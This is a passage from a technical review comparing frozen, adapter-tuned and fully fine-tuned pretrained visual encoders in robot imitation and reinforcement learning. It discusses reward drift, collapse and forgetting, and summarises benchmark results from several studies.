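# Freezing versus fine-tuning pretrained encoders in robot reward and policy learning

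## What is frozen, what is trained, and what an encoder does for a robot

In robot learning, a visual encoder is the neural network that turns a camera image into a list of numbers, called features, which the rest of the system uses to work out how the robot should move. Robot builders increasingly reuse encoders already trained on photographs or video, often of scenes with no robot in them. They then have to decide whether training on the robot's task may change the encoder's weights, the millions of adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Freezing the encoder leaves every weight unchanged, while fine-tuning it continues training some or all of them.

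The choice between freezing and fine-tuning an encoder is usually described as a trade-off. Frozen features can miss details that the task needs. Fine-tuning during the robot's own training can make the features of different images indistinguishable or, if the reward is computed from those features, change which behavior is rewarded. Whether this description is right depends largely on what the encoder is used for.

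### From image to movement

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) estimates that a modern encoder often reduces these to about a thousand features. The features then go to a policy head, a second network that outputs the robot's next action. The encoder and head together make up the policy.

In *Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control*, Xiao, Radosavovic and colleagues (2022) built an early system known as MVP. They trained a network to serve as the encoder by hiding roughly three quarters of each of about 700,000 pictures, mostly of people handling objects, and having the network fill in the missing patches. For control, they reduced the encoder's output to 128 numbers, joined these to another 128 describing the positions and speeds of the robot's joints, and fed the result to a small network, the head, which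 output a change in each joint angle. Heads have since grown larger. In *HIVE-Bench*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 20 encoders on two-armed tasks using a head with 139 to 156 million parameters, more than many of the encoders have. The head received separate features for every patch of the image instead of one summary.

A policy can learn in two main ways. In imitation learning, it learns from demonstrations. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to output whatever action the expert took in the same situation. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries things out, receives a numerical reward, and learns to maximise its total reward. Both methods train the network by trying to lower a single number called the loss. After each batch of data, software works backwards through the network to compute a gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each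 weight moved slightly. An optimiser then uses the gradient to adjust the weights. Any loss that trains behaviour in this way is a control objective, and the question about freezing is how far back into the encoder its gradient may reach.

### Two jobs for one encoder

MVP uses the features only as the policy's input, but a robot can also use an encoder's features to measure its own success. In Murphy's general picture of an agent, the agent computes rewards itself by comparing its internal state with a goal. Feudal networks, one of the designs in the survey, do this with learned features: a high-level manager picks a subgoal in feature space, and the low-level worker's reward depends on its distance to that subgoal. A robot with a camera can encode a picture of the finished task and its current view, then compute a reward that falls as the distance between the two sets of features grows.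 This is called a visual reward function, and it saves the designer from writing a reward by hand for every task or fitting sensors to every object. The pattern of distances it relies on is called the reward geometry.

Fine-tuning an encoder can change a reward computed from distances between its features, even when a policy trained with it behaves the same. Suppose fine-tuning halves one of the features. A policy head that trains alongside the encoder can double its weight on that feature, and the robot moves as before. The policy only needs the information to remain in a form the head can use. A distance formula has no adjustable part to compensate, so the feature's contribution to the distance halves too, and the robot gets a different reward for the same behaviour.

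When the encoder only feeds the policy, a bad change to the encoder shows up as failed tasks. But when the encoder also computes the reward, the reward can rise during training just because the encoder measures progress differently, while the robot gets no better at anything. Researchers therefore need to check success with a measure that does not depend on the encoder. One option is to keep a fixed copy for the reward and a trainable copy for the policy, though this requires running both.

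### The options, from fixed to free

With a **frozen encoder**, only the head and any connecting layers receive a gradient. No backward pass runs through the encoder, so the software need not keep the encoder's intermediate results. If the training images are a fixed set of demonstrations, it can also compute their features once and store them. *JEPA Dots* (2026), a paper on a model for language-guided robot control, reports parameter counts for two comparison policies with frozen encoders. The smaller has 92.4 million parameters in its vision and policy parts, of which 86.8 million are frozen and about 5.6 million are trained. The larger has an encoder of 305 million parameters, but only 5.7 million parameters are trained. The same stored encoder can serve every task, with one new head for each new task.

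An **adapter** is a small trainable module inside or alongside a network whose own weights stay fixed. Sharma, Fantacci and colleagues (2023), in *Lossless Adaptation of Pretrained Vision Models for Robotic Manipulation*, used a bottleneck: the module squeezes a layer's input x down to far fewer numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function h, and expands the result again. Its output joins that of the pretrained layer:

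new output = pretrained layer(x) + W_up · h(W_down · x)

The adapter's weights start close to zero, so the network behaves as it did before when training begins. In a vision transformer of 86 million parameters, the adapters train 0.74 million parameters at the input stage and 0.4 million in the middle layers. The "top adapter" sits after the encoder and is also present in the frozen baseline, so it amounts to part of the head. The pretrained weights don't change, but the training signal must still pass back through the frozen layers to reach an adapter near the input, so an adapter saves more in memory and storage than in computation.

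An adapter also adds a little work every time the robot acts. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) measured how much two kinds of adapter slowed the language model GPT-2. The slowdown was 21% and 30% when the model processed one input at a time, but only 2% to 3% when it processed 32 at once. A single robot is normally in the first situation because it has only its current observation to process.

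Their own alternative, **low-rank adaptation** or LoRA, avoids the delay. Take one weight matrix W₀ of the pretrained network, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is much smaller than d or k

Training updates only A and B. B starts at zero, so the correction does too. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a common size in vision transformers, a rank r of 8 means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, or one in 48. After training, an engineer can add BA into W₀, and the merged network runs exactly as fast as the original. Subtracting BA restores the pretrained weights. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, mainly because the optimiser keeps no running statistics for frozen weights. The file stored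 for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

**Partial fine-tuning** updates some of the encoder's own layers and keeps the others fixed, without adding modules. Hu and colleagues report a baseline that trains only the last two layers of GPT-2. The choice of layers affects the amount of computation as well as the result. The backward pass can stop at the earliest trainable layer, so training only the last layers takes less computation than training the first ones. The designer stores a new copy of the changed layers for each task.

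**Full fine-tuning** starts from the pretrained weights and updates all of them. Designers usually limit the changes with a lower learning rate, which controls how far each update moves a weight. In Liang and colleagues' runs, the rate is 0.00001 for the encoder and 0.0001 for the new head, so the head learns faster. In *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) multiply the encoder's learning rate by a range of factors, where a factor of zero freezes the encoder. Full fine-tuning needs memory for a gradient and optimiser statistics on every weight, and each task needs its own stored copy of the encoder. Even so, *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) describes it as the more typical approach in robot learning, and freezing as the one that uses fewer resources.

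**Training from scratch** needs the same gradient computation, memory and storage as full fine-tuning, but the weights start at random values, so the encoder has to learn everything about images from the robot's own data. It is an important control in experiments. If a frozen pretrained encoder does no better than one trained from scratch, pretraining has helped little on that task.

### Collapse, reward drift and forgetting

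Three different things can go wrong when the weights move, and a toy encoder with two features is enough to tell them apart. Let the features be

z = (a × object position, b × arm position)

with positions in metres along a line, and let the reward be minus the squared distance between the current features and the goal features. The numbers a and b stand in for the encoder's weights. Written out, the reward is −[a² × (object's error)² + b² × (arm's error)²].

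Suppose the arm is at its goal and the object is 0.3 m from where it should be. With a = b = 1, the reward is −0.09. If training lowers a to 0.1, the reward becomes −0.0009, a hundred times closer to the perfect score of zero, even though nothing has moved. If training instead doubles both scales to a = b = 2, the reward becomes −0.36. This is **reward drift**, in which the same behaviour receives a different reward because the encoder used to compute the reward has changed.

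Shrinking a alone does more harm than doubling both scales. Doubling both multiplies every reward by four, which keeps the ranking of behaviours the same, although any value estimates the robot learned on the old scale are now wrong. Shrinking a alone changes the ranking. At a = b = 1, the scene above scores −0.09, while a second scene with the object in place and the arm 0.1 m off scores −0.01, which is clearly better. At a = 0.1, the second scene still scores −0.01, but the first now scores −0.0009. The robot therefore gets a higher reward for positioning its arm correctly and leaving the object out of place than for placing the object correctly with its arm slightly off.

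**Collapse** happens when the encoder maps different images to nearly the same features, so that distances between them carry no information. In the toy example, this means a = b = 0. Every scene then has features (0, 0) and a reward of 0, which is the highest value that minus a squared distance can take. An encoder trained directly to raise this reward can therefore do so by shrinking a and b toward 0. In the first scene, the slope of the reward with respect to a is −0.18a, so an update with step size 1 multiplies a by 0.82. Twelve updates bring a to about 0.09 and the reward to about −0.0008, with the object still 0.3 m out of place. Training on any scene in which the arm is off target shrinks b in the same way. A real encoder is more flexible than this one, but it can also collapse by giving the same output for every image, including the goal image.

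Applying a **stop-gradient** to the goal's features would not be enough to prevent that shortcut. A stop-gradient passes a value forward but lets no training signal flow back through it, so it would keep the goal's features from moving toward the current ones. But with a single goal, a flexible encoder could still output the goal's features for every image and score zero.

All this assumes that the encoder is trained to raise its own reward, which most systems don't do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm receives the reward as a plain number and makes well-rewarded actions more likely. No gradient runs back through the distance formula into the encoder. When the encoder does change, it is usually because of some other loss, and the risk of collapse depends on which one.

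An imitation loss works against collapse, because a head that received the same features for every image could not match an expert who reacts to what is in view. Measurements by Liang and colleagues fit this. They computed the participation ratio of the features, roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary. Across encoders, it ranged from 3.15 to 23.62 before fine-tuning and from 5.67 to 7.04 afterwards. Some encoders' features became much less varied, but none became nearly constant, and success rates rose.

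Predicting reward also trains the encoder to distinguish images, provided the reward varies. If the reward is almost always zero, a constant encoder predicts it almost perfectly. Murphy explains that designers facing sparse rewards therefore often add a self-prediction loss, which trains the encoder so that its next features are predictable from its current ones. An encoder can trivially minimize this loss too, by outputting zero for every image. The common remedy is to predict the features of a slowly updated copy of the encoder, with a stop-gradient on that copy. Theorists have proved that this prevents collapse for linear encoders, but Murphy lists convergence as an open problem for the nonlinear networks that robots use. The possibility of collapse in the toy example is therefore weak evidence about any particular robot. Checking for collapse requires examining that system's features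 under the loss that trained them.

**Forgetting** is the loss of a pretrained network's abilities through fine-tuning. If the toy encoder had a third feature, c × object colour, and were fine-tuned on a task where colour never matters, c could drift to zero without making the robot worse at that task. The reward would not change either, as long as the object had the same colour in the goal picture. But the encoder would then be useless for sorting blocks by colour. Sharma and colleagues object to full fine-tuning because it degrades the model on its original tasks, so a robot with many tasks needs many copies of the model.

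Freezing the encoder prevents all three harms because its weights don't change. Adapters and LoRA protect against forgetting because they keep the pretrained weights intact, and an engineer can remove the added parameters. But while those parameters are in place, the features are different, and a reward computed from them can drift just as it can under full fine-tuning.

### Why early work froze the encoder

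Xiao and colleagues gave two main reasons for freezing the encoder in MVP, and neither concerned rewards, which they wrote by hand. A frozen encoder cannot overfit to the current setting, so it keeps general features that later tasks can use. Training also takes much less compute, because no gradient has to pass through the encoder. They could train an image-based policy in about five hours on a single consumer graphics card, but when they unfroze the encoder they needed eight cards to run the same number of simulated robots. These are good reasons to freeze an encoder that is already adequate, but a pretrained encoder may have a small *a* from the beginning. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) measured a large loss of action-relevant detail in frozen features.

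## What a frozen encoder leaves out in small imitation policies

That measurement comes from work on CoRP (Compressed Representation Policy), which researchers at the company X Square Robot and the Swedish university KTH presented in October 2026. CoRP learns by imitation and has 48.9 million parameters, while many of its competitors have billions. The researchers kept it small so that they could change one part, retrain the policy and attribute any difference to that part.

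### How CoRP turns an image into actions

CoRP's encoder is a small vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them together. It starts from the weights of DINOv2, a model pretrained on about 142 million unlabeled images. The encoder produces 256 tokens from each image, one per patch, and each token is a list of 384 numbers.

The tokens go to a resampler, which reduces the 256 to 48. The resampler has 48 trainable vectors called queries. For each query it scores every patch token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs a weighted average of the tokens. The instruction affects what comes through. A text encoder turns it into a vector u, and two learned functions, γ and η, use u to adjust each query:

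adjusted query = query × (1 + γ(u)) + η(u)

An instruction about a bowl and an instruction about a drawer can therefore draw different details out of the same image.

The last part, the action generator, takes these tokens together with the instruction and the state of the robot's joints, and outputs 12 actions at a time. It trains by flow matching. Software takes a demonstrated sequence of actions a, draws random noise ε of the same shape, and mixes the two:

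a_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τa, with τ between 0 and 1

The generator receives the mixture and predicts a − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. When the robot acts, the generator starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted direction for ten steps to reach a usable sequence. The squared error of the prediction is CoRP's main control objective, and in the standard version its gradient reaches every weight of the encoder.

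### Frozen, fine-tuned and trained from scratch

The team compared encoders on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with one robot arm and four suites of ten tasks. A single policy learned all 40 tasks and then attempted each one 50 times, for a total of 2,000 trials. CoRP succeeded in 97.0% of trials with the encoder fine-tuned, 77.2% with the encoder frozen and the rest of the policy trained, and 78.1% with an encoder of the same design that started from random weights. π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a policy built on a pretrained model of images and text) with 3.3 billion parameters, scores 96.9%.

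On this benchmark, pretraining on 142 million images helped only when the robot's own training could update the encoder. Chance variation over 2,000 trials accounts for a point or two, which easily covers the 0.9-point gap between the frozen and random encoders but is far too small to explain the 19.8-point gap between the frozen and fine-tuned ones.

The frozen and random encoders tie on success, but their training losses suggest that they fail for different reasons. The frozen policy ended with a higher training loss than the fine-tuned one, so it matched even its own training demonstrations less closely. This would be expected if the frozen features lack something the task needs, or encode it in a form the policy can't easily use. The random encoder reached a lower training loss than the fine-tuned pretrained encoder but failed more often in the trials, which is ordinary overfitting.

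### What the action probe measures

*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* attributes the frozen policy's failures to missing detail, and its main evidence is a probe, a small model trained on fixed features to test what information they contain. The team took each finished policy, fixed its encoder and resampler, and trained the probe to predict the demonstrated actions from the resampled image tokens. The probe learned from 80% of the episodes, and the team scored it on the other 20% with

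R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average action)

The fine-tuned policy's tokens gave an R² of 0.81 and the frozen policy's gave 0.24, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than predicting the average. The probe's average error was 7% of each action's normal range with fine-tuning and 16% without. In a two-dimensional map of the features, images from the same stage of a task lie closer together after fine-tuning and follow a clearer order from early to late.

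The large gap does not establish that DINOv2's own output lacks the detail. The probe is applied to the tokens after the resampler has reduced them from 256 to 48, so some of the loss may happen there. A second probe on the raw patch tokens would distinguish loss in the encoder from loss in the resampler, but the team reports none. The comparison also favours the fine-tuned encoder, because the policies were trained on all the demonstrations, including those later used to test the probe.

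The probe's score also predicts success poorly when the other encoders are included. The team ran the same tests with ResNet-34, a similarly sized convolutional network (an older design that slides small filters across the image).

| Encoder in CoRP | Success on LIBERO | Probe R² |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 transformer, fine-tuned | 97.0% | 0.81 |
| DINOv2 transformer, frozen | 77.2% | 0.24 |
| Transformer from scratch | 78.1% | 0.59 |
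| ImageNet ResNet-34, fine-tuned | 74.5% | 0.73 |
| ResNet-34 from scratch | 82.1% | 0.54 |

The frozen encoder has by far the lowest R², yet it beats the ImageNet ResNet, whose R² is three times as high. A policy that completes 77% of its tasks must be getting object positions from the images, its only source for them. The frozen tokens therefore probably contain much of this information, in a form that the action generator can partly extract but a small probe mostly cannot. Fine-tuning would then make the information easier to use, and perhaps add some.

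### A case where pretraining lowered success

The two ResNet rows show that pretraining on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, lowered success by 7.6 points even though the team fine-tuned the encoder afterwards. Fine-tuning apparently does not always correct a bad starting point, which makes it hard to draw a simple rule from these results.

Nearly all of the drop comes from LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share a scene and only the instruction differs. Success there fell from 72.8% to 37.0%, while on the other three suites taken together it rose slightly, from 85.2% to 87.0%. The policy's tokens contained enough information to identify the task, since a classifier reading them was correct every time. The team concludes that the policy lacked the fine visual detail to carry the task out. That conclusion fits badly with the probe, which found more action information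 in the pretrained ResNet than in the random one.

Success on LIBERO-Goal also depends heavily on how many tokens reach the action generator. Passing all 256 tokens instead of 48 lowers success from 95.8% to 55.8%, while no other suite loses more than 9 points. The experiments used one random seed, so an unlucky run could explain part of the ResNet result, and a second seed would be more informative here than another probe. They also did not include a transformer pretrained on ImageNet labels, so it is unclear whether DINOv2 helps because of how it was pretrained or because transformers generally benefit more from pretraining.

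The 97.0% and 77.2% results come from the same single seed. A 20-point gap is harder to attribute to chance than a 7.6-point one, but its size is uncertain. The tasks are a closed set, and LIBERO's trials resemble its demonstrations, so the experiment does not test generalisation to new objects, rooms or lighting. CoRP did well on a second benchmark with randomised textures and lighting, but the training data there contained 25,000 randomised demonstrations, and the team did not test a frozen encoder.

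Adapting only the top of the encoder may not be enough. *Atomic Policy* (2026) compares updating all twelve blocks of a vision transformer with updating only the top four. On a tabletop task, updating all twelve raised success from 40.0% to 64.0% with CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, and from 27.5% to 64.0% with DINOv3, DINOv2's successor. If recovering the missing detail only required rearranging the encoder's final output, updating four blocks should have come closer to those results. Freezing can also hurt far larger models. In *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026), it cut a vision-language-action model's success by 40%, though results for such models conflict.

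### The same comparison in 2023

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) supports CoRP's result. It ran nearly the same comparison three years earlier, on a policy that generates actions by gradually removing noise, much as CoRP does. The task was Square, in which a simulated arm fits a square nut over a peg, with 200 human demonstrations. The ResNets were pretrained on ImageNet, and the transformer came from CLIP.

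| Encoder | From scratch | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94% | 58% | 92% |
| ResNet-34 | 92% | 40% | 94% |
| ViT-B/16 | 22% | 70% | 98% |

Chi and colleagues tested each policy from 50 starting positions, so a two-point difference is a single trial, and the ResNets do equally well trained from scratch or fine-tuned. With frozen encoders, they score 36 and 52 points lower than when trained from scratch. The transformer fails when trained from scratch, probably because 200 demonstrations are too few for a network of that kind, and freezing a pretrained one is a clear improvement. Fine-tuning beats freezing in all three rows, by 28 to 54 points. Chi and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder with a learning rate ten times lower than the rest of the policy's.

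These results also show how much a claim about freezing depends on the comparison. Someone who had tested only the transformer, and compared a frozen encoder only with one trained from scratch, would have reported that frozen features succeeded.

The pattern held on a real robot that had to push a T-shaped block into an outline. The policy succeeded in 95% of runs with an encoder trained from scratch. It succeeded in 80% with features from R3M, an encoder pretrained on first-person video of people handling objects, and in 15% with ImageNet features.

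### Do trained encoders take part in decisions?

A frozen encoder's features cannot reflect what the robot is about to do. Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker* that this limitation matters more than the choice of pretraining images. In their account, an encoder trained together with the head does part of the decision-making.

The study began with a benchmark of four frozen encoders (ImageNet, R3M, MVP and VIP, another encoder pretrained on first-person video), four kinds of policy head and four simulated tasks. The frozen encoders trailed a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with the same heads by a reported average of 42%. Averaging the scores in the study's table gives 0.47 for the frozen encoders and 0.86 for the trained one, a gap of 39 points or a relative loss of 45%. VIP lowers the frozen average with a mean of about 0.15. The frozen ImageNet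 encoder averages 0.64 and nearly matches the trained encoder on the easiest task, scoring 0.92 against 0.96.

The benchmark does not isolate the effect of freezing, because the trained ResNet also had a modified output layer that preserves where things are in the image, while the frozen encoders ran as published. In a smaller experiment with the simplest head, frozen encoders averaged 0.26 over three tasks, the same pretrained encoders averaged 0.61 after fine-tuning, and the encoder trained from scratch averaged 0.68. Fine-tuning recovers most of the gap, so the output layer cannot be the main cause. Pretraining gave no visible benefit, at least with 200 demonstrations per task. Wang and colleagues did not test the very small datasets, down to five demonstrations, on which earlier work had found frozen encoders strongest.

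To test the claim about decisions, they devised a procedure called Visual Alignment Testing. It needs two tasks that look alike but require different movements, such as reaching for a mug and reaching for a tin of meat when both stand on the same table. The steps are:

1. Train a policy from scratch on each task, which gives encoders f₀ and f₁.
2. Freeze f₀ and train a new head on top of it for the second task.
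3. Compare this hybrid with the policy that learned the second task with its own encoder, f₁.

The encoders f₀ and f₁ were not interchangeable, even though both learned from the same kind of images, which suggests that they encode more than a description of the scene. On a simulated nut-assembly task with a diffusion head, success fell from 54% to 35% with the borrowed encoder. On a pick-and-place task it fell from 36% to 10%. On a real robot that had to drop a ball into a bucket, success fell from 100% to zero with an encoder borrowed from a policy that reached for the ball. This last result is harder to interpret, because demonstrations of reaching presumably contain no images of the robot carrying anything.

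Wang and colleagues support the comparison with a t-test, but the test is weaker evidence than it appears. They take the absolute difference between the two policies' results in each trial and test whether the average exceeds 0.05. Two equally good policies would also pass this test if they failed in different trials. The raw success rates are better evidence, and most of them differ enough that no test is needed.

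"Decision-making" may not be the right name for this effect. Maps of which pixels drive each encoder's output show that the encoder trained to reach for the tin responds mainly to the tin, and the one trained on mugs responds mainly to mugs. An encoder that has learned to ignore the mug will work badly in a mug-reaching policy, but a general pretrained encoder has not learned to ignore either object. The swap test therefore explains why a trained encoder is so good at its own task, but it does not show that a frozen general encoder must be bad at it. The swap result is consistent with the CoRP probe, in which fine-tuned tokens were much closer to the action than frozen ones.

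### The reply on behalf of freezing

If the detail is present in a frozen encoder's output but hard to extract, a better way of reading the output might work as well as changing the encoder. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*. They trained policies on 14 frozen encoders across ten tasks in MetaWorld, a simulated tabletop benchmark, with 25 demonstrations per task and five seeds, and looked for what the features lacked.

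One thing the frozen features lacked was information about time. When a gripper descends to a block, closes, and lifts it, the images before and after the grasp differ in only a few pixels, so the frozen features are nearly identical even though the correct actions are opposite. A head that receives almost the same input for "go down" and "go up" can only output something in between. Tsagkas and colleagues appended 64 sine and cosine values, computed from the number of steps since the start, to the features. Average success over all encoders and tasks rose from 56% to 63%. The added values helped even a policy that received the last 12 images, raising its success from 68% to 86% on four tasks.

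A clock is a crude fix that works when every attempt takes about as long as the demonstrations did. The researchers who proposed it expect it to struggle with long tasks that have several stages. CoRP's fine-tuned features line up by task stage without a clock, which suggests that training the encoder can supply some of the same information from the image.

The other gap was local detail. Many policies use one summary vector for the whole image, which mixes the object in question with the table, the shadows and everything else. Tsagkas and colleagues replaced it with attentive feature aggregation, or AFA. For a matrix F of patch features, it computes

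output = softmax(q · (F W_K)ᵀ / √d) · F W_V

where q is a trainable query, W_K and W_V are trainable matrices, d is the length of the query, and the softmax turns scores into weights that add up to one. The imitation loss trains q, W_K and W_V, and its gradient stops there.

In familiar scenes, AFA raised average success only from 63.1% to 66.4%. When lighting and table textures changed, it greatly improved success with most encoders, tripling it on some tasks, but it did not help CLIP or a transformer trained on image labels. A larger head with about as many trainable parameters did not produce the same gains on the tasks tested. On a real robot pushing a cube, policies with and without AFA each succeeded in 4 of 5 runs in the original scene. With distracting objects, altered lighting or a changed cube, the policy with AFA succeeded in all 8 runs, while the one without it succeeded in none.

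Some of the poor performance attributed to frozen encoders therefore comes from the layer after them. Liang and colleagues found the same by simplifying that layer. When they replaced the patch tokens of each view from frozen DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders with their average and changed nothing else, success fell in 23 of 24 combinations of encoder and task.

But no one has shown that better pooling closes the gap that fine-tuning closes. CoRP's resampler works on the same principle as AFA, with 48 queries instead of one, and it was also trainable in the frozen policy. That policy still lost 19.8 points in familiar scenes. AFA helps mostly in unfamiliar scenes, where the case for freezing rests partly on an untested assumption. In a follow-up, *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025), Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues argue for keeping the encoder frozen "to avoid diluting the representation",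 but they froze every encoder in both papers. None of the studies above tested a fine-tuned encoder with lighting or a table absent from the training data. Freezing may plausibly protect robustness, but showing that it does would require comparing frozen and fine-tuned encoders under those changes, with good pooling for both.

### No encoder is best everywhere

A frozen encoder that does well in one environment can do badly in another. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* compares nine frozen encoders with the same policy in three simulated environments, using 50 demonstrations per task. In MetaWorld, which has cartoonish graphics, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels did well and R3M did badly. When the task was to pull a coffee mug, the ImageNet transformer succeeded 46% of the time and R3M never did. In SimplerEnv, which imitates real robot set-ups,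 R3M did better, averaging 36% over six tasks against about 22% for the ImageNet transformer. In RoboCasa, which simulates household kitchens, the DINO encoders did well, apparently because they are good at locating objects, but no frozen encoder exceeded 8% on any of the eight pick-and-place tasks.

The team also looked for a quick way to predict which encoder would work. They trained a small probe on frozen features to recover the state of the simulated scene, including each object's position, orientation and shape and the robot's joint angles. The probe's accuracy correlated with policy success at between 0.69 and 0.87. Error in predicting the expert's actions, measured after training on five demonstrations per task, was a much weaker predictor, with no correlation stronger than 0.47 in either direction. This is another reason to interpret CoRP's action probe cautiously, though the two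 measurements differ in detail.

Fine-tuning changes the encoders' ranking again. In MetaWorld, every encoder the team fine-tuned beat its frozen version, but the gains varied widely. CLIP rose from 56% to 77%, overtaking the ImageNet transformer, which rose only from 65% to 68%. Liang and colleagues found a more stable ranking among five encoders, with a rank correlation between frozen and fine-tuned success of 0.70 on RoboCasa and 1.00 on RoboTwin, a two-armed benchmark. Five encoders is a small sample, though. A frozen comparison may well identify the best encoder to fine-tune, but it is a risky basis for the choice.

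## Adapters and small learning rates as a middle course

Fine-tuning beat freezing in every direct comparison above, but it produces a separate encoder for each task and may change the pretrained features a great deal. A designer can limit that change by training only a few added parameters, or by training all the weights with a small learning rate.

Adapters were already common in image classification and language processing when Sharma and colleagues brought them to robot manipulation in 2023. They wanted to match the success rates of full fine-tuning without changing any pretrained weights, and called this lossless adaptation.

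### The size and position of an adapter

For an adapter W_up · h(W_down · x) with features of width 768 and a bottleneck of 64, the count is:

- W_down: 64 × 768 = 49,152 parameters
- W_up: 768 × 64 = 49,152 parameters
- total: 98,304, or about 99,000 with bias terms

One block of a vision transformer of this width has about 7.1 million parameters, so the adapter adds 1.4% to it. Adapters in all twelve blocks add 1.2 million parameters to the encoder's 86 million. Sharma and colleagues used a bottleneck of 32, which halves the size of each adapter, and put adapters at only six of the twelve blocks.

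The two matrices start close to zero, but they can't both start at exactly zero. The gradient for each matrix depends on the other, so if both were zero, neither would ever change.

The bottom adapter sits at the first layer, which processes raw pixels. Pretraining photographs often show one centred object, while a robot's camera films a tabletop from close up with an arm moving across it. The middle adapters sit among the layers that hold about 90% of the weights. Those layers learned mainly to recognise objects, but a robot also needs to locate them. The top adapter is a two-layer network that is also part of the head in the frozen and fully fine-tuned policies, so the adapted policies differ from the frozen ones only in the bottom and middle adapters.

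### How close adapters come to full fine-tuning

Sharma and colleagues trained policies by behaviour cloning in three simulated suites. Metaworld and Franka Kitchen, in which an arm operates doors, knobs and switches, each had five environments filmed from three camera positions, with 25 demonstrations per environment. RGB-Stacking, in which the arm must place an oddly shaped red block on a blue one, had five sets of blocks and 100,000 demonstrations recorded from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The paper's total of 35 tasks apparently counts each camera position separately.

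The encoders were two convolutional networks (NFNet and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer, all pretrained on ImageNet labels. The bottom and middle adapters increased the encoders' parameter counts by between 0.6% and 1.6%.

| Suite | Encoder | Frozen | Adapters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaworld | NFNet | 44% | 82% | 94% |
| Metaworld | ResNet-50 | 39% | 80% | 88% |
| Metaworld | Transformer | 19% | 78% | 84% |
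| Franka Kitchen | NFNet | 12% | 39% | 42% |
| Franka Kitchen | ResNet-50 | 12% | 24% | 25% |
| Franka Kitchen | Transformer | 15% | 26% | 25% |
| RGB-Stacking | NFNet | 14% | 45% | 47% |
| RGB-Stacking | ResNet-50 | 14% | 48% | 49% |
| RGB-Stacking | Transformer | 18% | 49% | 48% |

In Franka Kitchen and RGB-Stacking, adapters come within three points of full fine-tuning, which is close to a tie at 40 trials per policy. In Metaworld they trail by 6 to 12 points but close about five sixths of the gap between freezing and full fine-tuning. The Kitchen scores are low partly because the policies in the table received no joint readings. With them, the adapted policies reached 54% to 58%. However, the objects in that suite never move, so a policy can do well by memorising which action goes with which arm position. Leaving the readings out makes for a fairer test of vision.

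The team also tested the adapters by position. In RGB-Stacking, policies without the top adapter did about half as well, and adding the bottom adapter to a policy with only the top one nearly doubled its success. In NFNet, the bottom adapter has only about 500 parameters, so some of the loss from freezing may come from a simple mismatch at the input, such as unfamiliar colours or contrast. Training only the last layers cannot correct such a mismatch where it arises, which may partly explain why updating only the top four blocks did so poorly in *Atomic Policy*. In the other two suites, policies still clearly trailed full fine-tuning until the team added the middle adapters.

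### From simulation to a real robot

Sharma and colleagues also ran the stacking policies on a real robot, with no training on real images and 100 trials per set of blocks. With NFNet, the success rate was 0% for the frozen encoder, 5% for training from scratch, 24% for adapters and 35% for full fine-tuning. When the appearance of the simulated training images was randomised, the success rate was 2% for the frozen encoder, 53% for adapters and 52% for full fine-tuning.

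The frozen encoder did worst in these trials, which is evidence against the idea that freezing protects robustness. Freezing might be expected to help with real images because the encoder was pretrained on real photographs and would otherwise be retrained on simulated ones. However, the frozen encoder succeeded only 14% of the time in simulation, so its success rate could not have fallen much.

The transformer, by contrast, failed every real trial after full fine-tuning, while the adapted version succeeded in 10%. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the fully trained transformer overfitted to the simulated images. Although 10% is still a low success rate, this is the only clear case in their paper where changing the encoder less worked better.

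### What "lossless" covers

Removing the adapters restores the original network exactly, but anyone who fully fine-tunes an encoder can also keep the original file, so the practical benefit of adapters here is that they take less storage. An encoder with 86 million parameters takes up about 344 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, while its bottom and middle adapters take up about 4.6 megabytes. For a thousand tasks, full fine-tuning takes 344 gigabytes, while adapters and one shared encoder take about 5 gigabytes.

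Adapters leave the pretrained weights unchanged but can still change the features, so a reward computed from those features can drift. In the toy encoder from the first section, an adapter that adds −0.9 times the object's position to the first feature has the same effect as cutting *a* from 1 to 0.1. Sharma and colleagues trained only by imitation and computed no rewards from features, so their results don't show how large this drift would be in practice.

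Adapters make the drift easier to avoid because one stored encoder can serve the policy with the adapters on and the reward with them off. Each image still needs two passes through the encoder. A second task with its own bottom adapter needs a third, because the two tasks' features differ from the first layer on.

If every adapter comes after the encoder, one pass through the encoder is enough. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used this layout with a frozen DINOv2 in *Factor-Aware Mixture-of-Experts with Pretrained Encoder for Combinatorial Generalization*. They trained one adapter for each of five factors, including lighting, object colour and camera position, and then a small network that mixes the adapters' outputs according to the image. Average success over nine Metaworld tasks with one to five of these factors changed was 54%, against 20% for a policy using DINOv2 without the adapters.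 The adapters learned from separate demonstrations of each factor, so extra data may explain some of the gain. Because the encoder is frozen, training the adapters would not change a reward computed from its output.

### Adapters depend on the encoder

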